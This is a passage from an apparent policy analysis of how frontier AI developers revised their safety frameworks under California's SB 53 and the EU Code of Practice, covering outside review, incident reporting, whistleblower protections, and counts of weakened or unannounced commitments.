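| OpenAI's FGF | Evaluate models, test safeguards, give opinions | "may solicit and obtain" |
| Anthropic's RSP 2.2 | Advise on tests of models and safeguards | "will solicit" |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | Review Risk Reports in public | "will work toward"; "will complete" in one situation |

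xAI made its firmest promise in its earliest text. In February 2025, xAI wrote that it "will subject Grok" to testing by "internal and qualified external red teams". The promise covered only future models that xAI had not begun to develop. xAI also planned to update the draft within three months, but took six.

The August version omitted the promise. xAI wrote that it worked with governments, testing firms and academics to identify which steps in building a weapon its models should refuse to help with. Identifying those steps doesn't show whether Grok's safeguards block help with them. xAI also cited outside assessments of its models' hacking abilities, so it was using independent testers for at least some purposes, but it didn't promise to keep using them. The text still listed external red teams as possible recipients of unredacted documents.

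xAI weakened this promise less than three weeks after announcing that it would sign the Code's safety chapter, which requires outside evaluation. The Code may therefore have replaced a voluntary promise with a stronger duty. But the public can't easily check whether xAI meets it, because the evidence goes to the AI Office. In the June 2026 text, "human expert red-teaming" is one of the things xAI considers, and the experts could all be its own employees.

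OpenAI's wording in the FGF is also weaker than the Code's. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluations and tests of safeguards for models near a new risk tier, so OpenAI could comply without consulting anyone. The Preparedness Framework does commit OpenAI to working with outside testers if OpenAI decides that outside testing is warranted and testers are available. California can probably enforce only the FGF's wording. However, OpenAI counts third-party evaluations among its evidence on thresholds, which suggests that it uses outside testing more regularly than "may" implies.

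Anthropic's changes are harder to classify. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic promised to seek input from outside experts while it developed and carried out its assessments, which could have meant an informal conversation with one specialist. RSP 3.0 describes a much more demanding review but requires it only in limited circumstances.

In a full review, Anthropic gives an outside organisation a Risk Report with almost nothing removed, and the organisation publishes its own assessment. The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they protect confidential information. Few other clauses in these frameworks are as strict about preventing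 a company from choosing a friendly reviewer.

Anthropic must complete a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". "Highly capable" again means past the threshold for automated AI research. The second condition seems to be there because outsiders can judge a report for themselves if they can read it. They can judge its reasoning, but they can't check whether the company left out an unfavorable test result.

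A required review may also come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and asks them to comment within 30 days. It hopes to have the reviewers finish before the board's review, and may require this later.

Anthropic has since strengthened the process in version 3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review of any Risk Report, even when neither of the two conditions applies, and requires the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. This makes it easier to find the right specialists, but it could leave nobody outside the company able to judge the overall risk. Version 3.4 also raises the threshold for automated research, which makes a mandatory review less likely in the near term.

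Anthropic (2026) says on its transparency page that Risk Reports are "subject to review by independent external parties", but does not mention these conditions, so a reader could easily conclude that every report gets an outside review. Williams and Freund point out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. Anthropic does use outside testers, including METR and the British and American governments' AI institutes, but that work is separate from the review of Risk Reports.

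Anthropic has kept another outside check in every version since RSP 2.2. About once a year, it commissions a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the models are safe, but this voluntary review meets part of the independent audit requirement that California's legislators dropped from SB 53.

### Responding to incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm.

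The Code of Practice and SB 53 differ on whether the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, to the AI Office. SB 53 counts a theft only if it results in death or injury, so California might never receive a report if hackers copied a model and did nothing visible with it.

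xAI's promises about incidents weakened before they became more detailed. In its February 2025 draft, xAI wrote that it "would" take all four of the responses that its December framework lists as optional, and that it would notify law enforcement immediately. By August, xAI had changed each "would" to "may". It had also dropped an idea for giving its AI agents identification numbers, which could have helped investigators trace an agent that caused harm on other companies' systems.

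In June 2026, xAI committed to investigating the causes and effects of a critical incident and to sending the incident report to the authorities by the legal deadline when a law requires it. The investigation is the more substantive addition, because the reporting commitment mostly repeats the law. The older responses that xAI kept are all still optional.

xAI also widened the ways in which it can learn of an incident. In August, it had argued that reports from outsiders are less useful for AI than for social media, because most people use AI in private. The June text nonetheless includes reports from users, from employees, and from companies that modify xAI's models or build products on them. These additions make sense because such companies may notice harm that xAI can't see in its own records.

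OpenAI's FGF describes a fuller process. Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff first decide whether an event is an incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain it and find the cause, and OpenAI takes steps to prevent a repeat. Staff also assess whether the law requires a report. A separate plan covers some cybersecurity incidents. The FGF doesn't define the severity levels or identify who assigns them, so an outsider can't tell which events would get a quick response.

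OpenAI writes that it will gather information for the authorities from "the investigation and remediation phase". Investigating a subtle failure could take months, but SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. OpenAI promises to meet the legal deadlines, so it would sometimes have to report before it knew the cause.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a commitment from its voluntary policy. In RSP 2.2, it committed to developing procedures for specific emergencies, including an attack on its model weights and a severe jailbreak, and to running exercises to practise them. RSP 3.0 omits this commitment, which has probably moved to the FCF, because Anthropic says that framework covers the response to safety incidents. Anthropic's description doesn't mention exercises, though, and procedures may fail in an emergency if nobody has practised them.

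### Staff who raise concerns

Employees are often the only people who can see that a company is ignoring its own framework. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling their managers, the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. According to the law firm Steptoe, employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask a court to stop it and recover their legal costs if they win. Once an employee has made an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the company.

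These protections matter at xAI because its June 2026 framework no longer contains the company's own provisions on staff reports. xAI also dropped two other provisions in that version. The table compares all four with California law.

| What xAI dropped | Earlier wording | What California law supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports that xAI isn't following its framework | "we allow", for all employees | An anonymous channel, but only for staff who work on critical safety risks |
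| A statement that employees can take urgent safety concerns to government agencies | Employees "have whistleblower protections" | Protection and a right to sue, for the same staff |
| Notice to law enforcement | "may notify and cooperate" | Notice within 24 hours, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Data on how much xAI uses its own AI | "may publish" | No publication; confidential summaries of the risks from internal use |

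California law replaces the framework's provisions on staff reports for the people most likely to need them. A safety researcher at xAI who learned that the company had skipped a promised test could report it anonymously, because breaking a published framework violates SB 53. Unlike the framework, the law also requires the company to give the researcher monthly updates on its response.

An engineer in another department may be worse off, because xAI's old promise covered every employee and every breach of the framework, however small. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation, but it doesn't require an anonymous channel. xAI may still have an anonymous channel for all employees, since the June text mentions "employee escalation" as a source of information about incidents, but the text doesn't promise anonymity or protection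 from retaliation.

SB 53's rule on notifying the police is firmer than xAI's wording that it "may" do so, but the rule applies in fewer situations. Suppose a user told Grok about a plan for a chemical attack and Grok refused to help. The February 2025 draft would have required xAI to contact the police immediately if it learned of the threat. SB 53 probably would not, because no critical safety incident has occurred when nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't escaped control. xAI could still call the police, and presumably would in a clear case, but its framework no longer mentions doing so.

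Anthropic strengthened its internal reporting rules in RSP 3.0. Under RSP 2.2, staff could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also ran the policy. Anthropic now gives them a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones. SB 53 also requires companies to share reports with their officers and directors quarterly, but Anthropic's process covers breaches of a voluntary policy and is open to all staff. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

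The public may learn less about internal reports of possible breaches under Anthropic's RSP 3.0 than under RSP 2.2. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic said it "will also periodically release information" about them. Under RSP 3.0, it "may" give public notice of a report, and only if the report proves correct and involves a material safety risk.

OpenAI's FGF has no clause on whistleblowers. The company's voluntary Preparedness Framework still lets any employee raise concerns about breaches and commits OpenAI to investigating them. The Code mentions reminding staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year, but only as one of several examples of a healthy attitude to risk.

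### What the public can see

xAI had said it "may publish" the data on internal use, along with test results, reviews of whether it was following its framework, and a survey of employees' views on where AI was heading. The June text omits all of these. The summaries that SB 53 requires with each new model partly make up for this.

The loss of the data on internal use is more serious than the word "may" suggests. If the share of xAI's code written by its models rose sharply, published data would give the public an early sign that AI was taking over AI research. Other companies treat that as one of their most important thresholds. Developers normally send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, but these are confidential, and a company could complete one without measuring how much code its models write.

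Since version 3.4, Anthropic's safety framework has required the company to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and try to give a brief reason. Its previous Risk Report had already met this standard, so the change turned an existing practice into a commitment.

The same revision reduced the number of employees who see unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic used to share them with all staff who have regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 people. Other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. But it relies on the readers of the unredacted version to object if the public version hides something important, and an objection could lead to an outside review. Two hundred people should be enough to notice a misleading redaction, provided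 that Anthropic doesn't choose only those least likely to complain.

Anthropic also removed its promise, made in RSP 2.2, to notify a US federal body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, its basic standard. By 2026 it was openly selling models with ASL-3 protections, so officials would have learned nothing new from a notice at that level. However, RSP 3.0 doesn't replace the promise with one to notify the government about models that cross the higher thresholds. The reports that SB 53 and the Code require go to California and the AI Office, not to the US federal government.

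## How many changes weakened a commitment, and how many were announced

Companies can revise a safety framework without weakening it. METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements of these documents, and a framework that never changed would soon fall behind the models it covers. But nobody can check whether a company has kept its commitments without knowing when they changed. SB 53 and the Code both require companies to explain their revisions, but neither guarantees the public a full list of changes.

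### What a company must disclose

When a company materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish only the new text and a justification, within thirty days. A company that reworded forty clauses could probably comply by posting the new framework with a paragraph of reasons, and readers would have to compare the two versions to find the changes.

The Code requires more detail, but fewer people see it. Zhu explains that signatories must send the AI Office a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed. The AI Office can therefore compare every version, while the public may see only a summary.

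The changelogs OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their compliance frameworks combine the two duties, so the public gets something neither law guarantees by itself. California could probably treat a missing changelog as a breach of the framework. OpenAI also promises to carry out a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code that its yearly assessment finds.

OpenAI had issued only one version of its FGF when Zhu collected the documents, so its promise was still untested. Anthropic didn't state in its FCF changelog whether it had raised or lowered the thresholds it revised.

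### How Zhu counted

To measure how much a reader can learn from accounts like these, Zhu took twelve revisions from a collection of 43 framework files and traced each one commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

A commitment here is any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A description of current practice, such as "we encrypt model weights", counts as a firm promise. Zhu looked for each commitment in the framework's next version and coded it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, and coded commitments that were new in that version as added.

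Zhu counted only material changes, meaning those that affect what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

The next step was to compare each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement post. There are three possible results:

- **Announced:** the account shows that this commitment, or a specific group it belongs to, changed in this direction.
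- **Partially announced:** the account mentions the commitment or its group but not what happened to it. Microsoft's line about "adjusting the update cadence" is an example, because it doesn't reveal that reviews would become less frequent.
- **Silent:** the account doesn't mention the change at all. In 2025 OpenAI weakened a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

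Zhu was fairly generous in coding changes as announced. Anthropic's post on RSP 3.0 did not single out the removal of the promise to delete model weights if security fell short. Zhu still coded the removal as announced, because the post explained that Anthropic was loosening its unilateral commitments as a group.

From these codes Zhu calculates a "silent revision rate" in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

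lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them, partially announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. The share of changes that went unannounced is 86% (18 of 21) if partial announcements count as unannounced, which is the strict rate, and 62% (13 of 21) if they count as announced, which is the lenient rate.

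### Most altered commitments became weaker

The table gives Zhu's results in date order. "Weaker" combines weakened, removed and relocated commitments.

| Date | Revision | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic RSP 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Feb 2025 | xAI, first to second draft | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
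| Apr 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Aug 2025 | xAI, second draft to final | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Dec 2025 | xAI, August to December text | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |
| Feb 2026 | Microsoft, first to second version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic RSP 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
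| Apr 2026 | Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Jun 2026 | xAI, December to June text | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |
| Jul 2026 | Naver, first version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The twelve revisions materially altered 306 existing commitments and weakened 230 of them, or 75%. Leaving out any one developer gives a figure between 67% and 78%, so the result doesn't depend on a single company. Three revisions, by Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

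The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakened commitments make up slightly less than half of all material changes, and additions make up more than a third. Meta's 2026 framework has 57 additions, so counting only changes to old commitments describes it poorly. But an addition can be as weak as "we may consult experts", and a new promise about manipulation doesn't replace a lost one about biological weapons.

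Zhu's rules also slightly raise the share counted as weakened, because they include commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these 54 mixed cases, the share falls to 70%.

Meta's new rule for high-risk models is one of the mixed cases. The wording in Meta's change log, "Deploy with mitigations", makes the change look like a bigger retreat than it was. The full text, which Zhu reproduces, allows release only if safeguards reduce the risk to that of "a moderate or lower model", much as the old rule did. It also calls for "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards would withstand attack.

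Whether relocated commitments count as weaker is also debatable. Zhu groups them with the weaker ones, but Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from the voluntary RSP to the FCF, which California can enforce, though the FCF's wording is less specific. There were only eight relocations, too few to affect the result.

A larger problem is that every change counts equally. Anthropic's removal of a promise to pause training counts as much as Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly reviews. The 75% figure shows that loosening was common, but not how much it reduced safety.

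### What companies told their readers

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes, and Zhu found 392 material changes in those eight. Companies did not fully announce 252 of them (a strict rate of 64%), including 118 that they did not mention at all (a lenient rate of 30%). They partially announced the other 134, about a third of all the changes, so a reader would learn roughly where to look but not what had changed.

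These pooled rates exclude xAI's four unexplained revisions. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The rates also exclude Anthropic's five redlined revisions, so they leave out both the least and the most transparent revisions.

Longer explanations did not make the changes much easier to find. Anthropic's account of RSP 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully announce 58 of the 86 changes. One of the changes it never mentioned was the end of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in six items totaling 358 words and fully announced about half of the changes.

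Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower silent rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Zhu also could not show that itemised changelogs work better than announcement posts. The strict rate was 61% for changelogs and 70% for posts, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Redlines have a clearer advantage. In a separate test, Zhu compared RSP 3.0 with 3.1 and found that five commitments had changed materially, all of them marked in the redline. Anthropic's two written summaries omitted one of these changes and only partly announced another. But a redline doesn't show what an edit means, and Anthropic published no explanation of whether those two changes made the policy stricter or looser.

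Zhu found that companies are less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, companies did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu sees this as a sign of "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between the formal structure an organisation displays and what it does. A decoupled organisation would describe what it adds and say less about what it weakens. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may just be proud of the new parts.

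This finding is less certain than the 75% figure. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% for changes that weakened a commitment and 30% for those that strengthened one. Companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the ones that weakened a commitment.

Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which did not fully announce any of the 23 commitments it weakened in its two revisions but fully announced 11 of the 17 it strengthened. Without Google DeepMind, the figures are 65% and 59%. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven had only two or four strengthened commitments to compare.

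### Before and after the legal deadlines

Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The same data can also be split at 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for developers began.

| Measure | Before Aug 2025 | After Aug 2025 | Before Jan 2026 | After Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of altered commitments that became weaker | 87% | 70% | 78% | 72% |
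| Strict silent rate | 56% | 68% | 60% | 67% |
| Lenient silent rate | 18% | 35% | 23% | 35% |

The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell somewhat and the share of unannounced changes rose, whether the cutoff is August 2025 or January 2026. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, because only two revisions with an account of their changes were made before August 2025, and only three before January 2026.

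The figures after January 2026 also mix different kinds of document. More than a third of the altered commitments come from RSP 3.0, a voluntary policy, and others come from Naver's revision, which has no clear link to either law. The other four revisions, by Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, are of documents that presumably also had to meet legal duties. In those four, 50 of 87 altered commitments (57%) became weaker, and the companies added 86 new ones. So in the frameworks most exposed to the new rules, more existing commitments still became weaker than stronger, but by a much smaller margin than the overall figure suggests.

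The silent rate did not fall after SB 53 began to require justifications for revisions. A company can justify a revision without listing the changes, so Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. A redline would meet this duty as Zhu describes it, although a company could hide an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. The AI Office could calculate the silent rate for signatories itself without a change in the law.

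### How reliable the counts are

After Claude's first round of coding, Zhu judged 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Three fresh runs of the model differed from Zhu's codes on at least one point in 249 entries, so Zhu went through those again.

Two other Claude models later coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. It was about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that the measure's inventor considers the minimum for tentative conclusions. The finding that most altered commitments became weaker is therefore more reliable than the rates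 of unannounced changes.

The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how changes are classified. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu rechecked the disputed entries, mostly because Zhu moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate counts both groups, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. It is the better choice for a reader who needs one number, although it includes changes the company did mention.

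Agreement among Claude models also can't rule out a mistake they all share. About a third of the material changes are in documents from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Nothing in the results suggests that the models favoured Anthropic, since its revisions have some of the highest shares of weaker commitments. But only human coders working independently could settle this, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

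The result also depends on whether changes are counted individually or by section. If a company loosens three sentences in one section and announces only one, Zhu's main count includes two silent changes. Zhu also counted by section, treating a section as announced if the company announced any change in it. The strict rate then falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### SaferAI's scores

In a project of the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed how good each framework was at a given moment. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A company that writes "may" gets a lower score than one that writes "will".

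Their results are mostly a baseline for the later rewrites. They scored Anthropic's RSP 2.2, not version 3.0 or the FCF, and only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in time for a comparison.

Companies' governance clauses fell furthest short of the best existing practice. A framework that combined the strongest governance clauses from all twelve companies would score 75%, but the median framework scored 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance methods from banking or aviation, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for weak governance clauses than for weak risk analysis.

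Two of the lowest scores involve dangers that a fixed list of risks doesn't address well. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues also list the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind that lowered their scores:

| Developer and revision | What changed | Part of the score that fell |
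|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Dropped the promise of outside testing of safeguards | Outside checks |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Replaced "would" with "may" in several places | Outside checks, escalation, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Replaced a list of what monitoring draws on with "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety cases "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
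| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Made capability thresholds less precise | Thresholds, risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Allowed deployment decisions to consider how much risk a model adds to competitors' models | Risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

These lists give accurate examples of weakening, but they leave out the commitments that were strengthened or added. In the same revisions, Zhu counted 17 weaker, 10 stronger and 7 new commitments at xAI, and 17 weaker, 7 stronger and 8 new ones at Google DeepMind.

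### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade companies' safety practices about twice a year, with safety frameworks as one of six subjects. The table shows the panel's last two sets of grades for frameworks alongside SaferAI's scores. A dash means the company was not in that assessment.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues | Institute, December 2025 | Institute, July 2026 |
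|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |

G42's third place needs a caveat, which Stelling and colleagues disclose: SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

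Anthropic's grade rose even though the panel objected strongly to RSP 3.0. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. But reviewers also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, risk tiers and outside review of its Risk Reports, and they now assessed the FCF as well as the RSP. Because a single grade covers all of this, it can rise even when a developer drops one of its most important promises.

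A one-step change in grade means little, because reviewers choose their own weights, not all of them grade every subject, and the panel's membership changed between the two editions. xAI's grade, for example, fell from D+ to D, but the July evidence sheet lists only the August 2025 framework, which was apparently also the basis for the December grade. The panel therefore seems to have graded the same text differently, and it did not assess either of xAI's later revisions. It also graded OpenAI on the Preparedness Framework but not the FGF, which was published six days before the evidence closed.

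The written comments are more useful than the grades. In December, the Future of Life Institute reported that companies fell short on independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards, compared with standards such as the Code. In July, after Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published new frameworks, reviewers still complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative, independent oversight was weak and it was often unclear who had the authority to stop a release.

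### Where the assessments agree

All three assessments found that companies had loosened important commitments and that many thresholds are hard for outsiders to check. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds when revising them. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The three assessments share material, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate studies would provide. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Zhu drew some of the examples that guided the coding from SaferAI's lists of changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so the agreement about those two companies in particular comes partly from shared examples.

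Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its policy in RSP 3.0, but it did not list everything it loosened. Stelling and colleagues praise Anthropic for "extensive public reasoning" and cite the revision as an example of how to change a framework openly, while Zhu found that Anthropic had not fully announced two-thirds of the changes.

Each method also misses things that another can detect. Zhu measures change, so the study has no findings on Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic or NVIDIA, whose commitments have stayed the same. SaferAI's scores cover those companies, but they measure whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's panel can take such flaws into account, but a letter grade doesn't show which clause led to it. None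 of the three had access to the confidential frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office.

Comparing texts also can't show whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its evaluations, although it had promised in its draft framework to share results. They also note that Grok 4 exceeded thresholds for cyber capabilities that xAI had set in the draft. The final framework, which xAI published the following month, no longer included those thresholds.

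## Whether the laws or other pressures explain the changes

A company that loosens a commitment soon after a law takes effect may have done so for other reasons. Zhu found slightly less loosening after SB 53 took effect than before, but did not claim that the law caused the difference. Better evidence comes from the wording and dates of the documents, comparisons between companies, and statements by people at those companies. On balance, this evidence suggests that the laws explain much of what companies added to their frameworks but not much of what they loosened.

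### Wording taken from the laws

Microsoft acknowledges the laws most openly. In its change log, it calls its February 2026 revision a "One year update following finalization of" the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a state law similar to SB 53. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two of the Code's four risks missing from the first version. The Code probably explains why Microsoft added them, but Microsoft set no thresholds for either and writes that it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

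Microsoft also tied the scope of its framework to the law. In 2025, it screened models it expected to have frontier capabilities, and any model that used more than 10^26 operations in its initial training. It now screens any model that falls under frontier rules in "applicable laws", such as the AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE. This probably widens the scope, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. But if lawmakers narrowed those laws, the framework would cover fewer models even if Microsoft didn't edit it.

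One change in the same revision goes against the Code. Microsoft used to repeat its in-depth tests of a model at least every six months, and now promises to repeat them only if the model's risk profile changes materially. It attributes the change to "emerging industry standards". The Code can't be the reason, because it also normally sets a six-month interval.

Meta borrowed legal wording without naming the laws in its change log. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* counts a model as "Frontier AI" if it took at least 10^26 "integer or floating point operations" to train, including later fine-tuning, which is close to SB 53's definition. Meta also promises to update the framework if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined", wording that closely follows the Code, which Meta refused to sign. Meta may have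 used the Code as a guide to its duties under the AI Act, which Euronews (2025) noted would apply to Meta whether or not it signed.

Shared wording is good evidence that a company's drafters were working from the legal text, but weak evidence of what the company would have promised without the law, since drafters can also use legal terms to describe something the company already does.

### Deadlines, launches and scheduled reviews

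| Document | Nearest legal date | Other event nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FCF, 19 Dec 2025 | 13 days before SB 53 took effect | None obvious |
| xAI's framework, 30 Dec 2025 | 2 days before SB 53 took effect | None obvious |
| Microsoft's framework, Feb 2026 | 1 to 2 months after SB 53 took effect | First anniversary of its framework |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Almost 8 weeks after SB 53 took effect | 2 weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out its AI R&D-4 threshold |
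| Meta's framework, 7 Apr 2026 | 3 months after SB 53 took effect | 1 day before Meta launched a new model |
| OpenAI's FGF, 28 May 2026 | 9 weeks before the EU's enforcement powers began | 5 days before OpenAI proposed a federal law |
| xAI's framework, 30 Jun 2026 | A month before the EU's enforcement powers began | None obvious |

The dates most clearly suggest that the law prompted Anthropic's FCF and xAI's two revisions. OpenAI's FGF came too late for California's deadline, so Europe's more likely prompted it, although the document addresses both jurisdictions' requirements.

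The timing of Meta's revision suggests that a product launch prompted it. Fortune (2026) reported that the new model, Muse Spark, was the first from Meta's Superintelligence Labs and that Meta's previous model dated from April 2025. Meta announced the framework and the model's safety report together in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and called the new framework "more rigorous". But SB 53 requires a public report with each new frontier model, so a launch can also create a legal duty. Meta may have rewritten its framework then because it would soon need a workable one.

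Deadlines can therefore explain when a document appeared, but not its contents. Anthropic had to publish something by 1 January 2026, but that deadline didn't affect whether it kept its promise to pause in February.

### Signatories, Meta and Naver

The clearest sign that signing the Code made a difference is the addition of manipulation to safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter and have all since added manipulation to a framework. Meta did not sign, and its April 2026 framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation. SB 53 also covers loss of control but not manipulation. The law does cover nuclear and radiological weapons, but Meta lists these only as an "emerging" area without thresholds, arguing that access to materials is the main obstacle to building them.

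The signatories weakened a larger share of the commitments they altered than Meta, which did not sign the Code. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI each revised a framework in 2026 that presumably also had to meet legal duties. In Zhu's data, they weakened 39 of the 63 existing commitments they altered (62%), while Meta weakened 11 of 24 (46%). Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach, since a model once had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to count as critical and now only has to "substantially contribute to" one. Meta published example limits for two tests of a model's behaviour, including MASK, less than three months before xAI deleted its own MASK limit.

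This comparison is weak evidence because Meta is the only non-signatory in it. The signatories also differ more from each other than from Meta. Google DeepMind weakened 38% of the commitments it altered, while xAI weakened 71%. Meta's first framework also covered fewer risks, so Meta had more to add.

The comparison for SB 53 is weaker still. Of the companies in Zhu's data that revised their frameworks in 2026, only Naver seems likely to fall outside the law, though that depends on how much computing power it has used. Naver weakened 11 of the 15 commitments it altered (73%), compared with 57% for Meta and the three signatories combined. The difference would be consistent with SB 53 discouraging companies from weakening their commitments, but it rests on one Korean company, and the only public English version of that company's earlier framework is a summary page.

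### Loosening before the laws

Companies were already loosening their frameworks when the documents were purely voluntary. OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 commitments it altered in April 2025, three months before the final Code and more than five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its changelog did not mention a new statement in a footnote that a model derived from another model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

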